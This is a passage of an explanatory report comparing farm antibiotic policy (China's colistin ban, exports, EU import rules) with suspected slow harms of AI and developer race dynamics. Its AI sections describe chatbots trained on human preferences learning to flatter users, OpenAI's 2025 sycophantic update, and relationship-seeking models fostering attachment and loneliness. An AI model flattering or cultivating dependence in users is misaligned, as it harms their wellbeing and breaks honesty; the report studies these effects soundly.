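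The petition also quotes Martin Makary, who co-wrote a 2018 article urging doctors to recommend antibiotic-free food. Makary was FDA commissioner when the agency issued its voluntary duration guidance in February 2026, and Roach hoped he would go further. Makary had resigned by the time the groups published their summary.

The groups say the law requires the FDA to withdraw approval for uses that are not shown to be safe. The 2014 appeals ruling makes this hard to enforce, because the agency can choose not to hold the necessary hearings. The FDA had not responded to the petition by 21 October 2026. The agency took twelve years to reject a similar petition from 1999.

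## China's colistin ban and the problem of leakage across borders

In April 2017 China banned colistin as a growth promoter, 17 months after researchers reported a gene that lets bacteria pass colistin resistance to each other. Resistance then fell quickly in Chinese livestock and more slowly in people. But Chinese companies kept exporting the drug, and farmers in other countries kept feeding it to healthy chickens.

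### A last-resort drug in animal feed

Doctors revived colistin, an old antibiotic, after decades of disuse because it still worked against some infections that almost nothing else could treat, according to National Geographic. Chinese doctors hardly used it before 2017. *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinese farmers had used it widely as a feed additive since 2009.

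Scientists had thought that colistin resistance would not spread easily, because every known case came from mutations in a bacterium's own DNA, which often weakened the bacterium and could not pass to its neighbours. Then routine monitoring of *E. coli* from Chinese livestock showed resistance rising too fast for mutations to explain. In *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1 in animals and human beings*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2015) mixed a resistant strain from a pig farm in Shanghai with a susceptible one, and between one in ten and one in a thousand of the susceptible cells became resistant.

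The researchers traced the resistance to a gene on a plasmid and named it *mcr-1*. The gene codes for an enzyme that alters a molecule in the bacterium's outer membrane, so colistin binds to that molecule less well. In infected mice, colistin cut the number of susceptible bacteria more than a thousandfold over three days, but it cut the same strain carrying *mcr-1* only a little more than tenfold.

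Liu and colleagues then tested stored *E. coli* and found the gene in 21% of samples from pigs at slaughter, 15% of those from raw meat, and 1% of those from hospital patients with infections. They concluded that the gene had probably started in animals. Part of the gap may come from comparing healthy animals with sick people. A better reason to blame farms is that Chinese doctors prescribed so little colistin that nearly all the selection must have happened in livestock, much as with nourseothricin in East Germany.

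### Why China moved quickly

Liu and colleagues published their discovery in November 2015. The team discussed the risks with the Chinese government, and the agriculture ministry announced the colistin ban on 26 July 2016, according to IBF's *UK-China collaboration informs animal feed antibiotic ban*. The ban took full effect on 30 April 2017. In the United States, the FDA proposed restrictions on penicillin and tetracyclines in 1977, but farmers could legally use those drugs as growth promoters until 2017.

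China's procedure was simpler than that of the FDA, which had to offer companies a hearing first. The ministry assessed colistin's safety under its own rules for veterinary drugs and then withdrew it as a growth promoter, according to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations legal database. The evidence was also more direct than anything the FDA had in 1977, because it concerned one drug and one gene that researchers had already found in patients. And colistin was becoming more valuable to Chinese medicine, since regulators approved it for patients in January 2017.

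The ban also restricted industry less than the FDA's proposals would have. Farmers could switch to other growth promoters, which remained legal until China banned them from commercial feed in 2020. Vets could still use colistin to treat sick animals and control disease in herds. Drug companies could still export it, which mattered because eight of the world's ten largest makers of veterinary colistin were Chinese. The fairest American comparison may be the enrofloxacin case, which also concerned a single drug and took the FDA almost five years.

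### Resistance before and after the ban

In *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared national records and new samples from before and after the ban. The first row of the table covers premix, a diluted form of the drug for mixing into feed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colistin premix produced | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) |
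| Pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 34.0% of 3,396 (2015–16) | 5.1% of 2,781 (2017–18) |
| Chicken samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 18.1% of 2,614 (2015–16) | 5.0% of 2,887 (2017–18) |
| Healthy people carrying *E. coli* with *mcr-1* | 14.3% of 4,498 (2016) | 6.3% of 5,657 (2019) |
| Colistin-resistant share of *E. coli* infections in hospitals | 1.7% of 62,737 (2015–16) | 1.3% of 59,385 (2018–19) |

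The fourth row is some of the best evidence from any country that banning a growth promoter can reduce resistance in the general public. Denmark's volunteer studies had only a few dozen samples for most comparisons. The fall in hospital infections was much smaller, perhaps because hospitals had begun using colistin.

Because the ban covered all of mainland China, the researchers had no region without the ban for comparison, and something else could have caused the decline. The timing of the decline helps to narrow down the cause. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports monthly results from 13,630 stool samples from hospital patients. The share of samples with *mcr-1* was below 3% until late 2013, rose sharply from 2015 and peaked in October 2016. It began to fall in November, when trial reductions in colistin feed started,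 and fell faster from May 2017, just after the full ban.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the ban affected patients within a month. That is more precise than their data allow, because they averaged results over three months and filled in seven missing ones. An effect that fast would also be surprising, since Zhao and colleagues note that farmers could still use colistin made before the ban. But the rise and fall match the policy so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

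Other hospital studies found the same pattern. In Beijing, Zhao and colleagues found *mcr-1* in none of the *E. coli* from patients in 2009, in 1.8% in 2016 and in 1.0% in 2019. In Guangdong, *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* reports that the gene first appeared in *Salmonella* from patients with diarrhoea in 2012, spread rapidly from 2013 to 2016 and declined sharply from 2017.

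The decline was quicker than laboratory work had suggested. In 2015 Liu and colleagues had found that bacteria kept the plasmid after 14 days of growth without colistin, so they expected the gene to persist even if farmers stopped using the drug. Over several years on farms and in people, *mcr-1* seems to have put bacteria at enough of a disadvantage for susceptible strains to outcompete them. Some related genes are less of a disadvantage to bacteria, and CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020) reports Wang and colleagues' warning that these could replace *mcr-1*.

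According to CIDRAP, however, resistance in chickens did not fall in five provinces, and resistant *E. coli* became more common in people in 12 provinces. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector*, a review that pooled many studies of Chinese poultry, found *mcr-1* in 1,262 of 6,703 *E. coli* samples (about 19%) from before the ban was enforced and in 335 of 2,689 (about 12%) from 2017 to 2023. This fall is much smaller than the one in the national monitoring data. The pooled studies sampled different farms in different ways, so the national data are probably a better guide to the trend.

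There is less evidence on what farms used instead of colistin, because the national figures show only how much colistin use fell. *Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids* also tracked other resistance genes and found that ending colistin use had little effect on unrelated kinds of resistance.

### Exports to countries without a ban

China banned feeding colistin to animals for growth, but did not ban making or exporting it. *International manufacturing and trade in colistin, its implications in colistin resistance* (Umair, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) found that between 2018 and 2021 Chinese companies exported 2,665 tonnes of colistin as raw material and 2,570 tonnes as feed additive, to 21 countries. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted product to places where it is still allowed.

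The international trade in colistin for animals began before China's ban took effect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A game of chicken* (2018) tracked more than 2,800 tonnes of colistin shipped in 2016 for use in animals in India, Vietnam, South Korea and seven other countries.

Exports also don't seem to have made up for the lost Chinese demand. Liu and colleagues cite a market research report that put world farm demand for colistin at about 11,900 tonnes in 2015 and forecast 16,500 by 2021. According to CIDRAP's *Study suggests colistin still being widely used in animal feed*, the world produced only 4,292 tonnes in 2019, 96% of it for pigs and poultry. These figures come from different sources and may not count the same products, but the large gap between them suggests that China's ban reduced world use and did not simply move it abroad.

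Little had changed for the countries that kept importing colistin. Pakistan bought 702 tonnes of colistin feed additive from China and Vietnam between 2017 and 2020. Umair and colleagues found *E. coli* with *mcr-1* in 17% of samples from meat chickens around Faisalabad and in 25% of wild bird droppings. CIDRAP adds that the 18 Pakistani farmers interviewed did not know that feeding colistin to animals could affect human health. Bangladesh and Nigeria imported colistin for livestock even though both had banned its use on farms.

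In India, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least five companies advertising colistin as a growth promoter. One was Venky's, a large poultry producer that also sells animal drugs. On its packets, Venky's promised better weight gain and told farmers to add 50 grams to each ton of feed. A reporter bought some in Bangalore without a prescription. Venky's broke no Indian law. It said its antibiotics were for treatment, though mild doses could prevent disease and "may act as growth promoters". A subsidiary of its parent group later bought a newspaper advertisement to dispute the investigation (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2018).

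India banned colistin on farms in July 2019, according to The Poultry Site's *India bans the use of a human-critical antibiotic in poultry farms* (2019). Five years later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Indian poultry giant selling antibiotics for growth promotion on farms* (2024) found that Venky's was selling other medically important antibiotics to make chickens grow faster.

The American company Zoetis agreed to the FDA's 2013 request, but this voluntary agreement applied only to American labels. Zoetis could therefore keep selling antibiotics for fattening animals in India without breaking it. In 2018 shops in Hyderabad were selling these products without a prescription, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *World’s biggest animal drugs company sells antibiotics to fatten livestock in India* (2018).

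### Does acting alone only hurt local farmers?

A common objection to national bans on a farm antibiotic is that they raise local farmers' costs while foreign rivals keep using the drug, win the sales and continue to breed resistant bacteria. People make a similar argument against limiting AI in one country, usually about the United States and China.

The Chinese results are strong evidence that a country can achieve something by acting alone. The share of healthy people carrying *mcr-1* fell by more than half in three years, while farmers elsewhere were still using colistin. Much of the benefit therefore went to the country that bore the burden of the ban. But a national ban can't keep a gene out. *Mcr-1* had reached more than 50 countries by 2020, and the Bureau cites a study in which 11% of travellers to India came home carrying bacteria with the gene.

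The cost to farmers of giving up a drug depends on how much it was saving them and how much foreign competition they face. Denmark's phase-out raised the cost of producing a pig by only about 1%, and Sweden regulated pig prices when it acted. China exported about 10% of its pork and poultry, so most of its farmers were competing with each other under the same ban. Countries may be more willing to act alone when it is cheap, so these cases don't show that every country could afford to.

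A country that acts first can also lead others to follow. Sweden's ban helped bring about the European one, and CIDRAP reports that Japan and India restricted colistin after China did. But the discovery of *mcr-1* had alarmed governments everywhere, so the two countries might have acted without China's example.

### Europe's rule for imported meat

A country can also protect its farmers by applying its rules to imports. EU law now forbids exporters to the EU from giving the animals concerned antimicrobials to promote growth or drugs reserved for people (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). Legislators agreed to this in 2018 and intended it to apply from January 2022, but the detailed rules missed that deadline, according to The Dairy Site's *EU extends ban on use of certain antimicrobials in animals*. The EU began enforcing the rules through a list of approved countries on 3 September 2026.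 By then, European farmers had competed for twenty years with imports that did not have to meet the same standard.

Brazil was not on the new list for the main products it sold. In 2025 Brazil sold the EU roughly $1 billion worth of beef, or about 108,000 tons, according to ABC News' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026). It also supplied 32% of the EU's poultry meat imports in 2024. The EU objected that Brazil had not given sufficient guarantees about how farmers raised the animals. It did not say it had found banned drugs in any shipment.

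The rule has to rely on such guarantees because testing the meat may not reveal a growth promoter that the animal ate earlier in life. EU auditors visited Brazil in August and September and found its controls on poultry and honey adequate, but they did not examine beef. They noted weak oversight of companies that make poultry feed premixes, and Brazil fixed the problem during the inspection, according to EconoTimes' *EU Postpones Vote on Brazilian Poultry and Honey Export Access* (2026). Brazil evidently acted quickly because it risked losing a large market.

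Brazilian critics call the suspension protectionism. Robson Goncalves, an economist quoted by ABC News, described it as a political measure to shield European farmers from a new trade deal with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. The delay since the audit gives their claim some support. In October the European Commission said it would propose readmitting Brazilian chicken and honey, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Comissão Europeia sinaliza retomada das importações de frango e mel do Brasil* (2026). But member governments asked for more information and postponed a vote planned for 17 November, and an Irish farmers' group welcomed their questions. However, Brazil is the only Mercosur member that the EU suspended, which would be a strange way to keep out the whole bloc's meat.

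A health rule can protect both patients and farmers, which may explain its political support. Dunn (2026) reports in *Call to ban imports over use of antibiotics as growth promoters* that British farm and veterinary leaders have backed calls for a similar import ban.

Import rules still leave large gaps. The EU's rule covers only animals raised for its market, so a Brazilian company could keep separate flocks and give growth promoters to those raised for other markets. The rule has no effect on farmers in countries like Pakistan who use colistin to raise chickens for local consumers. It also doesn't apply to drug exports from Europe, and Umair and colleagues found that European companies were among those supplying colistin to Bangladesh and Nigeria.

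### Global promises

A treaty limiting farm use everywhere would close these gaps, but none exists. Dimuccio and colleagues describe international rules on farm antibiotics as mostly guidelines and action plans, with little or no enforcement. In 2016 all 193 members of the United Nations signed a declaration on resistance that called for stronger national regulation, but the colistin trade continued. In a second declaration in 2024, governments promised to try to reduce antimicrobial use in farming meaningfully by 2030, but set no numerical target.

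Demand for meat is pushing antibiotic use up. In 2018 the Bureau cited a forecast that antibiotic use in animals would rise 53% worldwide between 2010 and 2030, and fivefold in Indian chickens. That forecast came before China's wider ban in 2020 and may prove too high. Most of the forecast growth was in countries where farmers can buy antibiotics cheaply without a prescription. Umair and colleagues argue that farms there will need help with hygiene and disease control before they can do without the drugs.

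## Two suspected slow harms of AI: emotional dependence and loss of skill

Scientists could breed resistant bacteria in a laboratory long before anyone knew how many people resistance would kill. The suspected slow harms of AI are less certain, and some may not exist. Researchers have tested two of them on people: emotional dependence on chatbots, and the loss of skills that workers and students stop practising. There is more evidence for emotional dependence, but loss of skill would resemble resistance more closely because it would mostly harm people other than those who gained.

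### How training can reward flattery

AI developers usually train a chatbot partly by having people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a second program, called a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy.

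A slight preference for agreeable answers can make a chatbot much more agreeable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people pick the agreeable answer over the candid one 55% of the time. A standard reward model then scores the agreeable answer higher by *r* = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Full training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *β* measures how firmly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, and a chatbot that agreed half the time now agrees 98% of the time. Resistant bacteria take over a pig's gut in a similar way, because a small advantage acts repeatedly without anyone intending the result.

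Something like this happened at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

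Users noticed this flattery within days, and their complaints helped to end it. Milder flattery may attract customers instead. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objective advice.

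A developer that measures success by how often users return therefore has a reason to tolerate some flattery. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that using engagement or satisfaction figures to shape a chatbot can create a conflict of interest, because users rely on the developer's judgement but can't inspect the training. British vets had a comparable conflict when they earned a markup on the antibiotics they prescribed. Competition could worsen the conflict for developers, since one with a more candid chatbot might lose users to its rivals. But developers also compete on accuracy, and almost half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test did not choose the flattering chatbot.

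### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel better at first. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session and, on most days, less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring, so the chatbot doesn't account for the whole improvement.

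Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. The first version of the paper reported some advantages for voice, but in a revised version they detected no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions.

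People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so those who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot for company. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one. Most people also used it very little. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, which may have been too little for differences between the versions to appear.

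A much larger French trial included a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, scheduled it for January and February 2026. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant.

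This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness, because the people asked to have them were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence of a large effect. If nobody dropped out, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from each other. Few people would notice a change that small in themselves. Participants were also told to talk about personal matters every day, which most AI users don't do.

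Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested more ordinary use by asking 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day (a coefficient of −0.10), met more people in person and spent longer socialising. Some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give to AI.

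The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people went back to using AI, at −0.16. If AI use caused loneliness directly and quickly, the loneliness should have started to return by then. The break may have changed people's habits. The evidence is also modest, because chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first one about 3% of the time.

Flattery from chatbots may make people less satisfied with their social interactions without reducing the time they spend with others. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with an agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The first group did not spend measurably less time with other people.

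People may also come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, using models adjusted internally to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking models less, but showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Their psychological and social health did not discernibly improve. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced both the most enjoyment and the most attachment, so a developer that aimed only to please users could end up making them attached.

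### A year of chatbot use

The studies that followed people for longer did not randomly assign chatbot use. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect link, each additional standard deviation of earlier use was associated with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Earlier use had no significant direct link to well-being.

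Almost two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared differently. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so they could not tell which changed first. Their data fit both the idea that chatbots displace friends and the idea that people with less company turn to chatbots.

Another year-long study, of more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries, found signs that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that using them may then make the loneliness worse (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*). The second finding depended on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline in a broader measure of social connection.

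Emotional dependence therefore resembles antibiotic resistance in some ways. The user gets comfort at once and the developer gets a regular customer. The harm is hard to trace to chatbots because lonely people seek them out. Developers have conversation records that could help, whereas farms had no similar records of their bacteria. The delay may also be short, since the trials found effects within weeks.

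The largest difference is that dependence mostly harms the user, while a farmer who fed antibiotics to pigs mainly endangered strangers. Dependence also harms others to some extent, because a person who eats alone with a chatbot leaves a friend or relative without company too. But unlike the farmers, users have a personal reason to limit the harm, and can act on it if they notice the harm and are still able to stop.

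### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Courts have mostly dealt with sudden and severe harms from companion chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

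A lawsuit needs an identifiable victim and evidence of what harmed them. A death and a record of the conversations before it can supply both, even if the cause remains in dispute. The users that Zhang and colleagues followed had no comparable event to sue over. If a chatbot made each of a million people slightly lonelier, none of them could easily prove it or recover enough money to pay a lawyer. Liability can therefore give a company reason to prevent suicides but little reason to prevent a small, widespread increase in loneliness.

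### Doctors after they got used to AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how well doctors performed without the AI before and after they started using it.

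The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a drop of 6%, but it was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

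The study did not randomly choose which doctors would get used to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Unless the AI made them worse while they used it, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

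The fall may also have come from inattention rather than a loss of skill, if doctors had got used to a marker on the screen and looked less carefully without it. A few weeks without AI might have restored their old habits, but the study did not test for recovery. It is a good reason to run a better trial, but it can't show that AI permanently damages doctors' abilities.

There is little other evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. These users seemed to hand over more of their thinking to the tools, but people who dislike demanding mental work may be more likely to use AI in the first place.

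Lost skill does not always matter. Few people regret that clerks can no longer add long columns of figures as quickly as they once did. If AI could reliably do a whole job, society might lose little when people forgot how to do it, and AI is improving fast enough to reach that point in some fields before their current experts retire. The loss matters most where people must notice AI's mistakes or take over when it fails. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Someone who has never learned the work would probably also find such mistakes harder to notice.

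Students have more to lose than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill at all. But schools that test students without AI would see within a term if an AI tutor had weakened learning, and could still remove the tutor and teach the same students again. That makes poor tutoring easier to correct than antibiotic resistance.

### Why employers may stop training people

Beginners in many professions learn by doing routine work that an expert could do faster. An employer that gives this work to AI saves money now, but fewer people become experts later. The employer may lose little, because experts change jobs and firms can hire people trained elsewhere.

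Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm saves $50,000 by using AI instead of training a beginner, who would have become an expert worth $150,000 to the firm ten years later. If only one beginner in four would have stayed that long, the firm's expected loss is $37,500, so it saves money by not training anyone. Its rivals make the same calculation. More generally, a firm trains a beginner when the chance of keeping them, *q*, is greater than *g*/*c* (one in three here), where *g* is the saving and *c* is the value of the expert.

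A planner looking after the whole profession would train the beginner. Even discounted at 5% a year, the loss of the expert comes to about $92,000, well above the $50,000 saving. The same discount rate led a planner to accept the harm in the earlier farm antibiotic example, but here the problem is mainly that each firm bears only part of the loss.

Loss of skill would have all four properties of a delayed, shared harm. The employer gains at once. The shortage of experts would be easy to miss at first, because if careers last 40 years and a profession stopped training people, about three-quarters of its experts would still be working ten years later. The shortage would eventually affect every employer, as well as patients or clients who had no part in the decision. And nobody could easily trace one patient's missed cancer to a hospital that had cut its training years before.

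Economists usually reply that beginners can pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, as apprentices have long done. This works less well if AI does a beginner's tasks for almost nothing, because employers would then have no reason to hire a beginner at a wage a person could live on. Young people may also hesitate to pay for a skill that AI could make worthless.

Professions have defences that farming lacked. Medical regulators can require trainees to perform a certain number of procedures, and could require that some be done without AI. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. If such a rule applied to every hospital, careful hospitals would not be at a competitive disadvantage, much as a national ban on growth promoters protected Swedish farmers who had already given them up.

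### The comparison with social media

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that AI safety work neglects harms that build up through repeated use. Developers can copy a dangerous answer, test for it and assign someone to fix it, but they have nothing as clear to inspect when a user's judgement changes gradually.

Li and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and reasonable, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all. Over many conversations, however, the chatbot could learn which explanations the user accepts and keep supplying them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other view.

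Social media is partly similar. A feed can show someone only harmless posts and still give them a very narrow view of the world. Feedback can also shape what people do next. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, users who got positive responses to moral outrage expressed more of it later. A chatbot might create a tighter feedback loop because it can write replies to suit one person and may remember earlier conversations, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

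The argument is persuasive about what current safety tests can miss, but less so about how much harm they are missing, because researchers still dispute how harmful social media is. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little or no difference for the rest. Antibiotic resistance would be a much firmer precedent, since doctors can see a drug fail to kill bacteria.

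Small effects can matter if they reach enough people. Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, and loneliness follows a bell curve. If "severely lonely" means at least two standard deviations above the old average, the share of users who are severely lonely rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among 100 million users, that is about 600,000 more severely lonely people, although the average user would barely notice a change.

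An effect of 0.1 standard deviations after a month could reach 1.2 after a year if every month added the same amount, stay at 0.1, or disappear as people adapted. The evidence so far on whether such small effects grow is mixed. In the trials of relationship-seeking models, attachment grew over four weeks. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people were more inclined to seek advice from the agreeable chatbot early on, and this difference persisted. Zhang and colleagues found only tiny associations after a year, which counts against rapid growth, but this is uncertain because many people left the study.

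Other studies found no harm, or a benefit. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 first-year students. Students who texted a randomly chosen peer became less lonely, while those who used a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. This suggests that chatbots are a poor substitute for people, but not that they make anyone lonelier. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots designed for mental health care can bring small to moderate improvements in depression.

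These results don't necessarily conflict with the French trial. Talking to a chatbot may not take an isolated older person away from anyone, whereas a student or a parent might give up time with friends or family to do it. The average effect across all users could therefore be close to zero even if some people were badly harmed and others helped.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that many separate harms from AI could worsen each other until they added up to a catastrophe. For instance, a society that had lost its experts might be slower to notice when AI systems went wrong. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help.

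### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could test for a slow harm by randomly varying how much people use a chatbot, or how agreeable it is, and following them for several years. If the harm accumulates, the difference between the groups should widen over time, whereas if people adapt, it should shrink. An accumulating harm should also be larger for people assigned to heavier use, and it should appear in things that other people can confirm, such as how often participants see their friends.

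A null result would be convincing only if the trial was large enough to detect the smallest effect that researchers had decided in advance would matter. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 12,500 people, and detecting one of 0.02 takes about 78,000. Few universities could pay for a study of that size, but large developers have hundreds of millions of users and routinely test new features on some of them. In those tests, developers could measure loneliness as well as usage and let independent researchers check the results.

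To measure loss of professional skill, hospitals could test how well doctors work without AI before introducing it and at regular intervals afterwards. If a health service introduced the AI at different hospitals in a random order, researchers could use the hospitals still waiting as a comparison group. They could also take the AI away for a month to see whether performance recovered, which would separate lost skill from lapsed attention. Trainees would need a separate study, because a doctor who learned with AI from the start has no earlier performance without it to compare.

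These studies will become harder as AI spreads, because fewer people will never have used it. Herbert Williams Smith had the same problem finding British farms that did not use antibiotics. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. Researchers can still ask users to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, but people who have stopped using AI may differ from people who never started. A hospital that wants a baseline of its doctors' skills before AI has to test them before it installs the software.

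## Competition, safety promises and lobbying among AI developers

A farm that gave up growth promoters on its own lost money on every pig while its neighbours kept the price down. The companies that build the most capable AI models describe a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading American developers increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone.

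Economists have mostly modelled this problem for sudden catastrophes, such as losing control of a very capable AI system, rather than for slow harms such as emotional dependence or loss of skill. The pressure to keep up with rivals could operate in both cases. But a catastrophe would also harm the company that caused it, whereas antibiotic resistance mostly harmed people with no connection to the farmer who used the drugs.

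### Why a developer might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

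In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

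In an example with invented numbers, four equal firms race for a prize worth 100. If all four race, there is a 30% risk of a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 100. Without a catastrophe, each firm has a one-in-four chance of the prize, so racing is worth 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 100, or −12.5. If one firm leaves and the risk falls only to 28%, leaving is worth −28. The firm therefore keeps racing, although all four would do better if nobody raced.

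In this example, a firm's exit reduces the risk of a catastrophe by only two percentage points, so the firm would leave only if a catastrophe cost it more than 875. If its exit did not reduce the risk at all, no loss would be large enough to make it leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which every firm bears the cost of a catastrophe, so that cost does not affect each firm's decision to race. A company's incentive to hold back therefore depends heavily on how much doing so would reduce the risk.

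Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety. Limiting computing power, a popular policy, could therefore make AGI less safe in such a market. Mergers could reduce the risk, though governments usually try to prevent them.

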